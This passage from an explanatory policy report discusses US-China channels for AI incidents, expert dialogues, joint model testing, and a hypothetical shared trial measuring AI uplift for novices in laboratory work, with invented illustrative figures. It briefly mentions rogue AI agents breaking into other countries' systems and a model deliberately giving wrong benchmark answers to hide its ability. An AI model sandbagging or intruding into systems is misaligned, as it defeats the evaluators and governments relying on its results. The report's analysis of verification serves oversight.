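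The White House didn't explain who would run the channel or which incidents would count, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). Before the summit, Bessent had given rogue AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups as examples of the risks.

Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* also thought mainly of computer incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into systems in the other country. The technology analyst Paul Triolo pointed out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. The channel would also need technical staff.

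A channel like this could be fast, but it doesn't suit evidence about uplift, because a worrying trial result isn't an incident. If a new model made novices four times as likely to complete a laboratory exercise, nothing would have gone wrong yet, and neither government would have to contact the other. The two countries could add a separate trigger, such as a developer's decision that a model has probably crossed its threshold for known weapons. The message would need only the model's name and the decision, but a rival might learn from it which model was most worth stealing.

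The dialogue is the more promising part for states that want to compare evidence. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected Trump's meeting with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue.

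The September texts included a promise of another exchange by November. Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November and discussed AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent describes an agreement that no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

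The governments could therefore claim that the promised exchange took place. But these accounts describe a conversation between leaders, not specialists comparing tests, and none mentions biological weapons. If officials discussed biology in private, they haven't announced it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December.

Even a dialogue with few results could have some value. Chris McGuire, a former American National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September outcome might be close to the most the relationship would allow, but that talking could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue that the two countries should talk regularly before they need to. Officials who have already discussed how to run an internet-only comparison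 group will find it easier to interpret an alarming result from the other side.

### Scientists and testing institutes

Scientists can often talk when their governments can't. In March 2024, Chinese and Western AI researchers met in Beijing for one of the unofficial International Dialogues on AI Safety. They agreed in a statement that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or violate the BWC. The statement includes no test for "substantially", but it shows that prominent scientists from both sides take the danger seriously.

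Such meetings are quick to arrange and carry little risk, since the participants mostly discuss published work. They are less credible, however, because even an honest professor may not know what a military laboratory has found, and can't commit a government to anything.

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021 illustrate the second problem. Scholars at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University helped write these principles for responsible science, with scientists from many other countries. When the BWC working group discussed a sentence about them in August 2026, the United States proposed deleting it. China said that "acknowledge" was as far as it could go, after an earlier draft had used "endorse". The two governments couldn't agree on the sentence, even though the guidelines contain little that either should find threatening.

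Government AI institutes have more authority and can run the tests themselves. In November 2024 the institutes of nine countries and the European Union formed an international network, which includes Britain, Japan, Singapore and the United States but not China or Russia. Its first three joint exercises, which ended in July 2025, covered general knowledge, performance in different languages and the behaviour of AI agents, but did not measure biological uplift. One aim was to learn how much small differences in test set-up change a result.

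The American and British institutes went further in late 2024, when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They published joint reports on the tests, which included biological abilities. This is the closest existing precedent for comparing biological evidence between states. The testing was fast enough to finish before the models came out, and the two governments could discuss sensitive details in private because they already share intelligence.

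This closeness also limits how much other states can learn from the example, because Britain had little reason to suspect the United States of hiding a dangerous model. An exchange between the United States and China would be more useful, but both sides would withhold more information.

The two governments could start by sharing methods instead of results. Explaining how to choose a comparison group, or how to score a model that refuses to answer, reveals very little. It would also help each government interpret what the other later publishes. Bessent's "best practices" could include these explanations, and the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China set up in 2025, could take part.

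### A shared trial, step by step

A more ambitious exchange would have each country run the same trial at home and share only the totals. Two countries, A and B, might do it like this:

1. They choose a harmless laboratory exercise whose methods are already public. They agree on who counts as a novice, how long people have and what counts as success.
2. Each country recruits 900 novices and randomly divides them into three equal groups. One group has only the internet. Another also has an open-weight model that both countries can run. The last has the internet and the country's own best model.
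3. Before anyone starts, the countries exchange their plans for analysing the results. At the end, each gives the other a digital fingerprint of its raw data, a short code that would no longer match if someone later changed the file.
4. On an agreed day, they exchange the number of successes in each group. They keep the conversations and laboratory notes to themselves.

The invented results below show what they might learn.

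| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Success with internet only | 60 of 300 (20%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |
| Success with shared model | 75 of 300 (25%) | 111 of 300 (37%) |
| Success with own best model | 90 of 300 (30%) | 96 of 300 (32%) |
| Risk ratio, shared model | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Risk ratio, own best model (95% interval) | 1.50 (1.13 to 1.99) | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.35) |

The ratios, which account for how well novices did without AI, suggest that A's best model helped more than B's. B's novices had a slightly higher success rate with AI, but they also did better without it. They may have had more training, or found better material online, since the internet isn't the same everywhere.

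Both countries tested the shared model as a check on the trials themselves. It produced nearly the same ratio in both trials, so they were probably measuring something similar. Without the group that used this model, neither country could tell whether a difference in results came from the models or from the people and the laboratory.

Even so, the evidence would be weak. A's ratio is about 1.4 times B's, but the 95% interval for that comparison is 0.97 to 2.04, so the two models might be equally helpful. Each country would have spent about $11 million if its trial cost as much per person as Active Site's.

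Both countries have some reason to be honest, because neither wants a terrorist to start an epidemic that could reach its own people. But either might also want to hide how good its AI is or avoid pressure to restrict it. A government that wanted to look powerful could exaggerate instead. There are several ways to cheat:

- **Testing a weaker model.** Suppose 45% of B's novices would have succeeded with its real best model, a ratio of 1.5. B could test last year's model and report 32%. A might notice that B's supposed best model did worse than one anybody can download, but the gap is only 15 people and could easily be chance.
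- **Helping the comparison group.** B could test its real best model but give the internet-only group extra teaching, so that 42% of them succeed. The ratio for its own model would again be 1.07. The ratio for the shared model would fall to 0.88, though, and chance would produce a gap that large from A's 1.25 only about one time in 18.
- **Repeating the trial.** B could run it several times in secret and report the result it liked best.
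- **Inventing the data.** The fingerprint shows that nobody changed the file after the exchange, not that the file was true in the first place.

Observers from a neutral country would make most of these harder. Suppose, for example, that A thinks there is a 50% chance that B's best model gives novices only a small gain. If the gain is small, B reports a small gain 90% of the time. If the gain is large, B hides it and reports a small one 60% of the time. A report of a small gain then raises A's estimate of that chance only to 60%. If observers cut the chance of successful hiding from 60% to 20%, the same report raises the estimate to 82%.

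The observers would need to watch the recruitment, the teaching and the scoring. They would also have to identify the model that B was using, and this is the hardest part. They could check that a particular file was running, but not that B had nothing better on another computer.

A state that can obtain another state's model doesn't need to rely on that state's word about it. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that did best in Reflection's virology comparison, comes from a Chinese company, and American researchers can test it. Exchanging evidence would add most for models that a country keeps private, but those are also the easiest to lie about.

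It would also be slow, since Active Site's team needed more than a year for one trial in one country, and A and B would have to negotiate first. By the time they exchanged results, both would probably have newer models. They could use the trial to learn how test scores relate to laboratory success, then exchange scores on an agreed benchmark for each new model. Those scores could arrive within days, though either country could deliberately have its model give wrong answers.

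The shared trial would not help one state judge whether another has a secret weapons programme. Such a programme would employ specialists, not novices, and could give them private data and design tools that the trial did not include. A country with a secret programme could therefore run the trial honestly and get the same result as a country without one. The result would also do little to ease the security dilemma, because each government fears what the other's own scientists are doing.
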